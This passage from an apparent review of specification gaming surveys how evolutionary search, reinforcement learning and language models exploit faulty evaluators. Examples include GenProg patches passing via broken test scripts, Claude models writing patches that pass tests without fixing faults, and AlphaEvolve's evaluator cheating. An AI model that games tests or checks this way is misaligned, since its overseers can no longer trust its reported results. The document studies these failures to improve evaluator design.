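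They also found that the software doesn't let a player on their last life advance to the next level of Montezuma's Revenge, although the original game does. One version of Go-Explore, which used a trained network to return to earlier situations, lost lives to get past hazards or back to a room's entrance quickly. As a result, it often reached the treasure room at the end of a level on its last life and couldn't advance. The researchers fixed this by ending each game at the first death, which removed the benefit of dying.

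Whether a bug helps therefore doesn't depend on how much search it takes to reach. Even random play can reach a harmful bug. Toromanoff and colleagues report that BattleZone sometimes froze, and that more than 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the game.

| | Raises the score | Lowers the score or blocks progress |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker searches reach it | Deliberate deaths in Road Runner | Freezing in BattleZone |
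| Only stronger searches are known to have reached it | Blinking cubes in Q\*bert | Rollover in Montezuma's Revenge |

The score rollover is good evidence that stronger search reaches untested parts of an evaluator, but not that it games the evaluator more. The rollover makes a good player's score too low, so selection disfavors triggering it. Counting every bug that a search triggers would therefore overstate how many it exploits.

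### Later finds in games

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection, contains 26 newer anecdotes from across machine learning. The closest to the Q\*bert case comes from NetHack, a game of dungeon exploration. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character located somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. They gave it extra rewards based on a language model's judgements of what counts as progress in the game. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, far more than the researchers had expected.

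The agent had never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mould, killed it and ate it, which made the agent hallucinate. While the agent hallucinates, the game changes the appearance of every monster at random. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success.

Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had not found this exploit, and the researchers speculated that theirs did because it was a more powerful search. That is plausible, since the agent had to find and eat a particular monster before the exploit became possible. But they had changed what the agent was rewarded for as well as how much it searched, so the case is weaker evidence about search budgets than the two Q\*bert measurements.

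A case from the building game Minecraft points the other way. Researchers at OpenAI trained agents first on videos of people playing and then by trial and reward. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears without the player having made it. The reward function counted these phantom items, but agents could not use them to make anything else. An agent that had learned from a broad range of videos used this glitch and failed to make even a wooden pickaxe. Another agent avoided it after learning only from the first few minutes of human games, in which players make basic tools properly. Dharna and colleagues suggest that real tools lead to much larger rewards later, so an agent that already knows how to make them has little reason to use the glitch.

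Planting bugs on purpose gives researchers more control than collecting stories about them. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) describes an experiment with planted bugs in Ms. Pac-Man and in CartPole, a simple game of balancing a pole on a cart. An agent that acted at random rarely triggered them. In CartPole, an agent trained only to play well triggered at least one of the two bugs in a median of 706 out of 1,000 games, and one trained to look for bugs did so in 984. The figure of 706 is high largely because the researchers placed the bugs at points that ordinary play often passed through. The result still shows that an agent learning to play can reach bugs that random actions miss, even when it gains nothing from them.

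Planted bugs also vary in how much they help agents. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid loopholes in games for language models and compared the models' win rates when they did and didn't use them. Reading a hidden file that contained the solution consistently helped. Errors in the game's logic had mixed effects. Some clearly raised the win rate, but models that triggered others often still failed to win.

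## Programs evolved to pass tests

Automated program repair searches for changes that fix a faulty program. The field produced some of the first systematic counts of undeserved scores, because wrong answers are unusually easy to identify there. A human programmer has often fixed the same fault already, so researchers can compare an evolved fix with a correct one. They can also run the evolved fix on tests that the search never used.

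### How GenProg works

GenProg, which Westley Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2009, applies genetic programming to existing software written in C. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests. At least one test fails because of the fault, while the others pass and represent behaviour that a fix should preserve. Each candidate is a patch, or list of edits. According to squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, the project's website, the edits insert, delete or move code, as human fixes often do. The search works as follows:

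1. Run the tests to find which parts of the program the failing ones use, and concentrate the edits there.
2. Generate random patches, copying any inserted code from elsewhere in the same program.
3. Apply each patch and run the tests. The score is a weighted count of the tests passed.
4. Copy the higher-scoring patches, recombine and mutate them, and return to step 3.
5. Stop when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

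### GenProg's exploits

People write tests to catch human mistakes, but GenProg produced patches that no sensible programmer would submit. Weimer (2013) described several in a conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. An early trial used nullhttpd, a small web server that attackers could take over through POST requests, which send data to a site. Five tests covered ordinary use, such as fetching the home page, but none checked that POST worked. GenProg's patch removed POST altogether. After the researchers added a sixth test, the search produced a good repair.

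When MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. The winning patch made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it has no items out of order. A test that checked whether the output contained the same items as the input would have caught this.

Another experiment stored the correct outputs in text files and scored candidates by how closely their output matched. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran. According to Lehman and colleagues, the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers.

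Most exploits raise only the score of the candidate that uses them, but this one disabled the evaluator for the whole population. The candidate that deleted the files therefore had no advantage over the others, and the search could have returned a winner whose code contained no exploit. A single such candidate can spoil a run even if selection never spreads it.

In another project, the evaluator limited how much processor time a candidate could use, to stop programs that would never finish. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses almost no processor time. This got around the limit but may not have earned a good score, since a sleeping program produces no output to compare. Weimer lists these programs alongside candidates that shut down the software running them and others that sent so many emails that Amazon's cloud service suspected the researchers of spamming. The shutdowns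 and emails look like side effects that did not improve the score.

Weimer suggests checking every test in advance by asking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. The sorting test would have failed this check.

### How many reported repairs were correct

In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 faults in large open-source programs, for about $8 each. Qi, Long and colleagues rechecked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They applied each patch, ran the original tests and compared the program's output with the correct output. They then studied the patches that passed and wrote a new test to expose each wrong one.

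| | GenProg patches | Faults with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Gave the correct output on the original tests | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

The other 304 patches had passed only because of mistakes in the testing software. Of these, 137 were for libtiff, a library for handling images. Most of its test scripts didn't check the image, only the exit code, which is a number a program returns when it finishes (0 means success).

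The remaining 167 were for PHP, a programming language. PHP's test script was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of the language, so a bad patch could crash the script meant to reject it. Linux typically reports such a crash as status 11 or 139, and an ordinary failure as 256. GenProg's code divided the status by 256 and dropped the remainder, so an ordinary failure became 1 and a crash became 0, which counted as a pass.

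Of the 110 patches that did give the right output, 104 were equivalent to deleting functionality. Typically, only one test used a faulty feature, and the patch removed that feature. One libtiff patch removed a safety check, reopening a known vulnerability that could let attackers run their own code.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a program that can only remove functionality from the code it patches. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 faults, and correct patches for three. GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct ones for two. This supports Lehman and colleagues' view that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the goal, at least when the tests are weak.

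Repairing the evaluator led to genuine solutions for Sims's creatures, but it did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues fixed the test scripts, added their new tests and repeated the runs that had produced wrong patches. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the faults, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it found none. One reason is that GenProg was able to build very few correct patches. A rival system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults, and GenProg could have built only three of those patches.

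The scoring also gave the search little guidance. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so no partial fix could raise their score. In that situation, evolution does little better than random sampling.

Some of the researchers who did this recheck had also built the rival system, so they had an interest in the outcome. However, they published the tests that expose the wrong patches, which lets anyone verify the count.

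### Scoring patches on tests the search never saw

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured how wrong the passing patches were. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs, all submitted by students in an introductory course. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one generated by a tool from a correct solution. GenProg used one set, and the researchers scored its patches on the other. Zhao and colleagues later used a similar design in SpecBench.

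In the main experiment, GenProg tried to repair the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. It received 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of those tests and ran 20 times on each version at each level, for a total of 62,240 runs. About 26 per cent of the runs produced a patch that passed every test supplied. The median patch passed only 75 per cent of the held-out tests. When the original program already passed most of its tests, a patch was about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

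Patches did better on the held-out tests when the search had used more of the instructor's tests, although the number of tests explained little of the variation. The source of the tests mattered more. Patches evolved against the tool's tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches evolved against the instructor's tests did on the tool's.

In one exercise, the program had to return the median of three numbers. One patch made it return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the tool's six tests, (2, 0, 1), met that condition, and its median happens to be the third number. The patched program passed all six tests, but it returned 8 instead of 6 for (6, 2, 8). It passed five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than the faulty original.

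Smith and colleagues also combined patches from different runs by majority vote, as Feldt had hoped to do with brake controllers. For GenProg, voting was no better than using a single patch. The students' own final programs also failed held-out tests, at a rate that did not differ significantly from GenProg's, so human programmers can overfit to a set of tests too.

### What happens when the space of patches grows

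Long and Rinard (2016) addressed the question of stronger search more directly in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They studied SPR and Prophet, two systems that don't use evolution. Both try a long list of possible patches, starting with the most promising, and return the first one that passes every test. SPR orders the list by hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a statistical model of past human fixes.

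Long and Rinard enlarged the list in two ways. They let the systems edit more places in the program, and they allowed more kinds of edit, such as conditions that use "less than" as well as "equals". They tried 16 combinations on 69 faults from the same collection, with a limit of 12 hours per search. For 24 of the faults, at least one version of the list contained a correct patch. Prophet's results on those faults, adding PHP and the other programs together, were:

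| Places to edit | Kinds of edit | Faults with a correct patch on the list | Correct patch passed first | Wrong patch passed first | Time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | basic | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 2,000 | basic | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 200 | extended | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| 2,000 | extended | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The largest list of candidate patches contained correct patches for five more faults than the smallest, but Prophet returned correct patches for nine fewer. Adding places to edit mostly used up the search time, while adding kinds of edit mostly produced more wrong patches that passed the tests. Over all 24 faults, 7 of the 22 patches Prophet returned from the smallest list were wrong, compared with 11 of 17 from the largest.

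The reason is that passing patches are far more common than correct ones. For the programs other than PHP, the smallest list in the table yielded 2,564 passing patches within 12 hours, and only seven were correct, a ratio of about 370 to 1. With the extended edits, the ratio was about 2,200 to 1. PHP has 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program, and the corresponding ratios were only about 16 to 1 and 33 to 1.

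Enlarging the search space changes the proportions of exploits and genuine solutions among the candidates, whereas searching a fixed space for longer draws more candidates from the same mixture. More time could not have raised Prophet's total on the largest list to the 15 correct patches it found with the small list. The result for a fault is settled once a wrong patch passes, so extra hours could have helped only with the seven faults where time ran out. Even if all seven had ended in correct patches, the total would have been 13.

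A longer evolutionary run often both tests more candidates and reaches new kinds of candidates. A GenProg patch can gain edits from one generation to the next, so a longer run can reach patches that a shorter one could not have built. Long and Rinard's result therefore gives a reason to expect longer evolutionary runs to produce more incorrect patches that pass weak tests, but it does not measure that effect.

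Ordering the list of candidate patches better led to more correct repairs, but making the list larger did not. On the same small list, SPR returned correct patches for 11 faults and Prophet for 15. Prophet did better because it ordered the patches using information that the tests did not contain.

### Patches written by language models

Tests are now also used to judge patches written by language models, both in benchmarks and as the reward in training. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often wrong patches pass such tests. The main experiment used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in Python software. For each task, Rajan gave a model a description of the fault, the tests and part of the developers' fix, and asked for up to three patches that would pass the tests without fixing the fault. A task counted as hackable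 if a passing patch behaved differently from the developers' fix when a program ran both on the same inputs.

Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 11 tasks, or 22 per cent. The more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three separate runs, an average of 58 per cent. Together the three runs covered 35 tasks, or 71 per cent. With the tests unchanged, using a more capable model and running it more times therefore both made such patches more likely to be found. If every task had been equally vulnerable, three runs would have covered about 93 per cent of them. They covered fewer because they mostly found patches for the same tasks.

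These rates probably overstate the problem, because some of the differences may be harmless. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the fault's description mentioned, the rates fell to 8 and 22 per cent. Sonnet 5.5 also did worse when it could not see the developers' fix, averaging 32 per cent, and nearly a third of the patches it then offered as wrong were actually the correct fix.

The model had also been asked for wrong patches, so Rajan examined 873 patches produced without that request, which other researchers had used as training data because they passed their tests. About 19 per cent gave a different answer from the correct fix on a case in the description. A reviewing model classified most of these differences as harmless or unclear, and 6.9 per cent of the patches as wrong. On a public leaderboard for another benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan found 12 of 1,344 passing patches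 to be wrong, or 0.9 per cent. Rajan cites another audit, TestJack, that rejected 43.5 per cent of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and attempts, and Rajan required much stronger proof that a patch was wrong, so 0.9 per cent is a lower bound.

Even the higher figures are a large improvement on GenProg, where 105 of the 110 patches that actually passed their tests were wrong. The tasks differ, but the contrast fits the view that better variation makes genuine solutions more common.

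Closing the loopholes has been difficult. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks in a benchmark called SWE-bench Pro, but Sonnet 5.5 could still hack 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. Rajan also asked a model to write tests that would block known exploits, and 62 per cent of the tests with a clear result rejected the correct fix. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes similar trouble in reinforcement learning. The developers audited their training tasks beforehand, yet made 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during the run, as the systems in training became more capable. Some of the fixes closed leaks, such as a correct patch that remained in a project's version history, but others only repaired broken tasks.

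### Gaming or overfitting

In the clearest cases, running the same kind of test on new inputs distinguishes an exploit from overfitting. A program that always returns an empty list is an exploit, because it passes a check for sorted order whatever list it receives. The median patch fails on new sets of numbers, so it is overfitted.

Patches that delete an untested feature are harder to classify, because they pass any new tests of the other features but fail the first test of the deleted one. Patches that store answers are also hard to classify. One patch in Rajan's training data recognised the random numbers that the tests used and looked up the answers in a table.

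The classification also depends on what the user wanted. In their GenProg retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that requiring a patch to match the developers' fix is probably too strict. In one of their experiments, a patch closed a security hole in a web server but disabled some text replacements. When they replayed past requests, the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. The patch could be a genuine solution for an owner who needs to block an attack while no programmer is available.

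Of the 414 GenProg patches reported, 304 (73 per cent) passed because the testing software was faulty. On a narrow reading, only these were exploits. If passing weak tests also counts as gaming, the total is 409 (99 per cent).

Overfitting and faulty test software need different remedies. More varied tests reduce overfitting, and held-out tests can measure what remains. Neither helps if the software that runs the tests reports the wrong result. PHP had by far the most tests of any program in the collection, yet 167 of its 196 reported patches were false passes.

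## Population size, diversity and novelty search

Two searches can score the same number of candidates but cover very different designs. One may test thousands of variations on its current best design, while the other keeps generating designs unlike any it has already tested. If exploiting a loophole requires a design very different from the current best, the first search will probably miss it. Experimenters influence which designs a search covers through the population size, the number and length of runs, and diversity maintenance.

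Most studies of these choices measured how well a search solved its task, not how often it gamed the evaluator. They are still relevant because selection depends only on the score, so the same obstacles that make a high-scoring exploit hard to reach would apply to a genuine solution at the same point in the search space.

### Many candidates or many generations

Luke, Balan and Panait (2003), in *Population Implosion in Genetic Programming*, divided fixed budgets between population size and generations in different ways, with 200 runs of each. One of their tasks was the 11-bit multiplexer. They also tried starting with 2,048 candidates and shrinking the population steadily to zero. The table gives the average error of the best program, so lower is better:

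| Population | About 26,600 evaluations | About 52,000 | About 102,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 230 | 128 | 90 |
| 2,048 | 353 | 122 | 47 |
| Shrinking from 2,048 | 197 | 92 | 53 |

The larger population ran out of generations before it improved much on the small budget, and the smaller population stopped improving before it had used up the large one. The shrinking population was statistically among the best choices on all four tasks at all three budgets.

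Theoretical results favor one large run on some problems and several smaller runs on others. Cantú-Paz and Goldberg (2003), in *Are Multiple Runs of Genetic Algorithms Better than One?*, studied problems whose score is a sum of separate parts. For a fixed amount of computation, one run with the largest possible population beat several smaller runs in most cases.

*A Large Population Size Can Be Unhelpful in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2012) proved that a large population can hinder the search when the score is misleading. Its candidates are strings of bits, and the best string is all ones. For strings of 100 bits, those that begin 00 score between 202 and 300. Those that begin 11 score only a little over 100 until roughly the first 23 bits are all ones, when the score jumps above 300.

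A string that begins 00 therefore beats nearly every early string that begins 11, and its descendants fill the population. The chance that a random starting population contains no string beginning 00 is about 6 per cent for ten candidates and almost zero for 100. Chen and colleagues showed that a large population almost never finds the best string in a reasonable time, but enough small populations running independently can.

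Many small runs would find an exploit behind a similar fitness valley more easily than one large run, but a large run would suit an exploit made of parts that each raise the score.

### How quickly an exploit spreads

Suppose that one candidate in a population of n outscores all the others, and that each place in the next generation goes to the best of s candidates drawn at random. An inferior candidate gets a place only if all s draws are inferior. If the inferior candidates' share of the population is Q, their share in the next generation is therefore Q<sup>s</sup>. From this, Goldberg and Deb, in a 1991 comparison of selection methods, estimated the takeover time, or the number of generations until copies of the leader fill all but one place:

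takeover time = [ln n + ln(ln n)] / ln s

In the walking-robot search, with 50 controllers and tournaments of three, this gives (3.91 + 1.36) / 1.10, or 4.8 generations. The formula assumes exact copying, so mutations that spoil some of the copies would slow the takeover.

An early leader can take over a population of 50 controllers in about five generations. A population 100 times as large takes only about twice as long, 9.7 generations. With a fixed budget, however, a larger population has fewer generations in which to converge. A budget of 5,000 evaluations lets 50 controllers evolve for 100 generations, so an early leader can take over in the first 5 per cent of the run. With 500 controllers, the same budget lasts only ten generations, and takeover takes about seven of them.

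After a takeover, mutation becomes the main source of new designs, because crossover between near-identical parents produces near-identical offspring. Suppose each candidate is a string of 100 bits and mutation flips each bit with a probability of 1 per cent. Mutating a copy of the leader produces a given string that differs by one bit about once in 270 attempts, and a given string that differs by five bits about once in 26 billion. The population can still reach more distant strings in several steps, but only if the intermediate steps don't lower the score.

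A population that has converged on a genuine solution will therefore find mainly the loopholes close to that solution.

### Novelty search

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, avoids this kind of convergence by ignoring the score. It selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe the method in detail:

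1. The experimenter chooses a way to describe behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up in a maze.
2. The program tests each candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It calculates the candidate's novelty, which is the average distance from its behaviour to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past ones.
4. If the novelty is above a threshold, the behaviour enters the archive permanently.
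5. The program copies and mutates the most novel candidates, then returns to step 2. It stops when a candidate happens to reach the goal.

Lehman and Stanley used novelty search to evolve neural networks that steered a simulated robot through two mazes. They also ran the same algorithm with a score for finishing close to the goal, and again with random selection. The harder maze had dead ends near the goal, and the only way through led the robot away from it first. With a limit of 250,000 evaluations, novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, the score-based search in three, and random selection in four. Novelty search and the score-based search both always solved the easier maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the score-based search about 56,000.

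Novelty search gives no advantage to an exploit that only inflates the score, but it does favour unusual behaviour produced by a simulator error. If a collision bug threw a robot through a wall, the robot would end up where no other had been, and the search would breed from it. Novelty search still needs a check for whether a candidate has reached the goal, and a wide variety of behaviours makes it more likely that one of them will trigger any fault in that check.

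### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites keeps the score but limits which candidates compete with each other. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give these steps:

1. The experimenter chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and some features, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid of cells.
2. The program generates random candidates, measures their features and scores, and keeps the best one in each cell.
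3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate there.
4. It measures the copy and finds the cell that matches its features.
5. The copy moves in if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the occupant, which the program then discards. The program returns to step 3.

The resulting map contains the fastest short, light robot, the fastest tall, heavy robot and so on. An exploit can't take over just by getting an enormous score. If it holds one of 1,000 occupied cells, it becomes a parent once in 1,000 steps on average, whatever its score, and it can't displace robots in other cells.

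The protection is weaker if the same trick works at every height and weight, because designs that use it can win many cells. Varied features don't guarantee varied designs. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) argues that the winners in different cells probably have much in common and occupy a small part of the space of possible designs. A map can also consist mainly of exploits. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) mentions that researchers have used MAP-Elites to generate images that fool neural networks.

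### The elbow-walker and the disabled gripper

Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to evolve a large map of gaits in simulation for a six-legged robot, so that it could quickly find one that still worked if a leg broke. The algorithm sorted gaits into cells by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground and kept the fastest gait in each cell. The researchers expected the cell in which no foot ever touched the ground to stay empty, but the search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

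This was a genuine solution, because the researchers wanted a fast gait for every pattern of foot contact and the robot did walk without using its feet. It benefited from the evaluator ignoring the first few tenths of a second, which the researchers had excluded so that the features would describe the settled gait rather than the starting position. Elbow-walking would not have been a solution if they had wanted a gait for a robot with no working legs, since it uses the legs, but they had chosen to measure foot contact.

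Ecarlat and colleagues ran a search that collected robot arm controllers that moved a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the arm learned to grasp the box and even to throw it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around. Instead, some controllers pushed the box towards the arm's base and then swept the gripper across the table into the box. The impact forced the gripper's fingers open around the box, so the arm could carry it.

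Whether this was gaming depends on why the researchers disabled the gripper. The controllers were a useful result if the aim was to learn what a damaged arm could still do, but they exploited an unenforced restriction if the aim was to study pushing without grasping. The first reading fits the stated goal better, because the arm did move the box to a new place. A physical test could change this conclusion, since a real gripper might stay shut or break.

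A search for a single best candidate would probably have discarded both behaviours. Walking on elbows is unlikely to be the robot's fastest gait, but it survived because it competed only with other gaits that kept the feet off the ground.

### Novelty in Seaquest

Pressure for novelty can also free a search from a poor solution, at some cost. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added it to OpenAI's evolution strategy and tested the result on 12 Atari games. They described an agent's behaviour by the contents of the game's memory at every step. These are the median scores from five runs of each version:

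| Version | What it selects for | Seaquest | Zaxxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES | Score | 960 | 9,885 |
| NS-ES | Novelty | 1,045 | 1,762 |
| NSR-ES | Score and novelty equally | 2,330 | 6,723 |
| NSRA-ES | Score at first, with more weight on novelty when progress stalls | 960 | 7,303 |

In Seaquest, the ordinary strategy produced submarines that never came up for air, like most of those in Chrabaszcz and colleagues' study. With novelty alone, the agents learned to surface in all five runs, and combining novelty with the score also made them better at shooting. The measure of novelty may have helped because it added up differences over time, so longer games tended to count as more novel.

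The adaptive version failed because it changed its weighting too slowly. It could shift 5 per cent of the weight every 50 generations, so over 200 generations novelty could count for at most 20 per cent. When Conti and colleagues allowed a shift every ten generations, the adaptive version did as well as the equal mixture.

Zaxxon had no such trap, and rewarding novelty there took effort away from improving the score. Rewarding novelty did not reliably lead to known exploits either. In Q\*bert, no version had a median score above 1,400 points, far less than the blinking-cube bug gives.

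Novelty could also free a search from an exploit that traps it, such as collecting the same bonus for ever in Bank Heist.

### How archives keep lucky scores

MAP-Elites replaces a candidate only when another scores higher. If the evaluator is noisy and tests each candidate once, a candidate with a lucky score can therefore keep its place long after better ones have appeared.

Suppose 100 candidates land in the same cell, all with a true quality of 50, and a single test has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 100 scores averages about 75. A new candidate with a true quality of 60 then has only about a 7 per cent chance of replacing the occupant. With 1,000 candidates, the average highest score rises to about 82.

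A map with hundreds of cells can hold hundreds of scores that are high only by luck. A search that retests its parents every generation is less vulnerable, because a lucky candidate is unlikely to score as well again. Averaging repeated tests also reduces this kind of error. Conti and colleagues averaged about 30 games per agent, which reduces it by a factor of about 5.5. Retesting the final map under new random conditions exposes the lucky scores that remain.

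### Searching for exploits in a hockey game

A study at the games company Electronic Arts is the clearest evidence that diversity helps to find loopholes. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to beat the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. They used reinforcement learning, not evolution, but their experiment compares repeating a search with requiring each search to find something different.

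Each agent controlled one attacker against the goalkeeper. It received a reward for scoring and smaller rewards for moving the puck closer and taking promising shots. The researchers let it act only once every five frames and smoothed its stick movements so that a human could play the same way. Training stopped when the agent had a 90 per cent chance of scoring or had stopped improving.

The researchers first trained 20 agents independently, using different random seeds. All ended up with one of two strategies. Nine used a snapshot, a quick shot, from the left of the goal, and 11 used a backhand shot from the right.

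Their new method trained agents one after another. When an agent finished, the program recorded its most common type of shot and its average shooting position over 100 goals. Later agents got no reward for using the same type of shot within two metres of that position. The program didn't record an agent's strategy if the agent scored in less than 10 per cent of its attempts.

Two searches of ten agents each found the original two strategies and eight more, five times as many as the earlier method had found with 20 agents. When the researchers first showed their results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The researchers had used an out-of-date version of the game, in which the developers had not yet fixed these exploits. The company did not reveal which six strategies these were, to avoid helping players.

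One of the two searches continued to 30 agents and took 48 hours. The first ten agents all found valid strategies, but only six of the next ten and three of the last ten did. This suggests that few strategies were left that this method could find. However, this is only one search, and the count depends on how a new strategy is defined. If the definition had ignored the type of shot, the researchers would have expected fewer strategies.

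Some strategies may also be legitimate ways to score rather than exploits, and two that differ only in position may exploit the same weakness in the goalkeeper. An expert still had to watch the results to decide which strategies were distinct exploits.

The list of known strategies had gaps. An early version of the software saved a strategy only when the agent shot, so it missed the goals that some agents scored without shooting. Another agent shot from two places. It took about a third of its shots from outside the two-metre circle around its average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for those shots.

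The two searches also found somewhat different strategies. Fuchs and colleagues warn that a repair has not necessarily worked just because the exploit doesn't reappear.

### More runs or longer runs

Independent runs are the simplest source of diversity. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, published in September 2026, Oved and colleagues measured how to divide a budget between more runs and longer ones. Each of the 40 runs per search program lasted 200 iterations, with one new candidate per iteration. From the records, they calculated the expected best score for every smaller number of runs and iterations. These were the best divisions for scheduling transactions:

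| Search program | About 800 candidates | Up to 8,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4 runs of 198 | 40 runs of 158 |
| OpenEvolve | 13 runs of 60 | 40 runs of 159 |
| AdaEvolve | 19 runs of 40 | 38 runs of 40 |

AdaEvolve's figures largely reflect the extreme exploit that appeared in two of its 40 runs. The best division of its budget between the number and length of runs suggests that both runs had found the exploit by iteration 40. If so, a random draw of 19 of the 40 runs, each stopped at iteration 40, would include at least one of them 73 per cent of the time. A random draw of four runs of 198 iterations would use about as many iterations in total but include one only 19 per cent of the time.

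OpenEvolve's milder exploit seems to have taken longer to develop. The best division for that method suggests it appeared only around iteration 159, so runs of 40 iterations would have missed it.

The exploit also affected the comparison of single runs, where AdaEvolve came first with an average of 4,766, ahead of EvoX with 4,255 and OpenEvolve with 4,229. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would have put it last.

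Rankings can also change without this exploit. On Cloudcast, the data-transfer task, EvoX had the lowest expected score of the three methods with one run and the highest with 40. Keeping the best of many runs favours a method whose results vary widely, whether the best result is a good program or an exploit.

### Discovery probability and winner share

In the hockey study, diversity clearly raised the chance of finding loopholes outside the most rewarding strategies. All 20 independent agents missed the other eight strategies, which would have been unlikely if more than about 14 per cent of such runs ended in one of those eight.

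The winner share need not rise when more strategies are discovered. If the snapshot was an exploit and the backhand was legitimate, the winner share among the independent agents was 45 per cent. The eight extra strategies do not change that figure, because none of them won a run under the original reward. They appeared only after the researchers stopped rewarding the strategies that usually won.

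Diversity can also lower the winner share by helping the search find a genuine solution that outscores the exploit. Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites often found a better overall solution than ordinary searches, in experiments they describe as preliminary. But if the exploit has the highest score of all, a more diverse search is more likely to find and return it. None of these studies measured discovery probability and winner share on the same evaluator with and without diversity maintenance, so the size of either effect is unknown.

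The outcome also depends on which candidates the experimenter inspects. An experimenter who takes only the highest-scoring candidate from a map may get an exploit that a narrower search would have missed. Inspecting the whole map can reveal exploits that never ranked first, so the experimenter can repair the evaluator before a longer search makes one of them the highest-scoring candidate.

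## Evolutionary search driven by language models

Most of the searches described so far changed their candidates at random and relied on selection to keep the useful changes. Researchers now also use language models to write the changes. The model takes a program and its score and generates an edited version, which makes useful edits far more common. Using a language model may also make exploits easier to find, because a model that can analyze code can sometimes identify how an evaluator might fail.

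### How a language model replaces mutation

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies a few simple programs, an evaluator and usually some advice.
2. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs and shows them to a language model.
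3. The model writes changed versions.
4. The evaluator runs each new program within a time limit and scores it.
5. The higher-scoring programs join the population, and the system returns to step 2.

In these experiments, most of the evolved programs were themselves search programs. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could, and received that object's score. One call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of quick trials, any of which might exploit a loophole. Counting only the evolved programs understates the amount of searching.

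A language model has the greatest advantage over random mutation when an exploit needs several changes at once. Random mutation rarely produces them together if the first changes lower the score, but a model may write them all in one edit if it can infer how they work together. It may also draw on similar exploits in its training data, or read the scoring code if the experimenter has left it accessible. But models tend to write programs that look like sensible answers, so they may be less likely than random mutation to find an exploit as strange as a brake controller that overflows its simulator.

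### What developers have reported

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited the evaluator instead of solving the problem. One cause was that the evaluator checked a condition at only some of the points where it had to hold. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) passes at all 11 points but is negative between 0.1 and 0.2.

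A finer grid narrows such gaps but doesn't close them. A safer approach is to design the evaluator so that it can err in only one direction. One of the 67 problems was to find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. The evaluator counted only the parts of the object that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout, so it could understate the volume but not overstate it. It certified a volume of at least 1.81 for the best object, whose actual volume the researchers estimate at 1.84.

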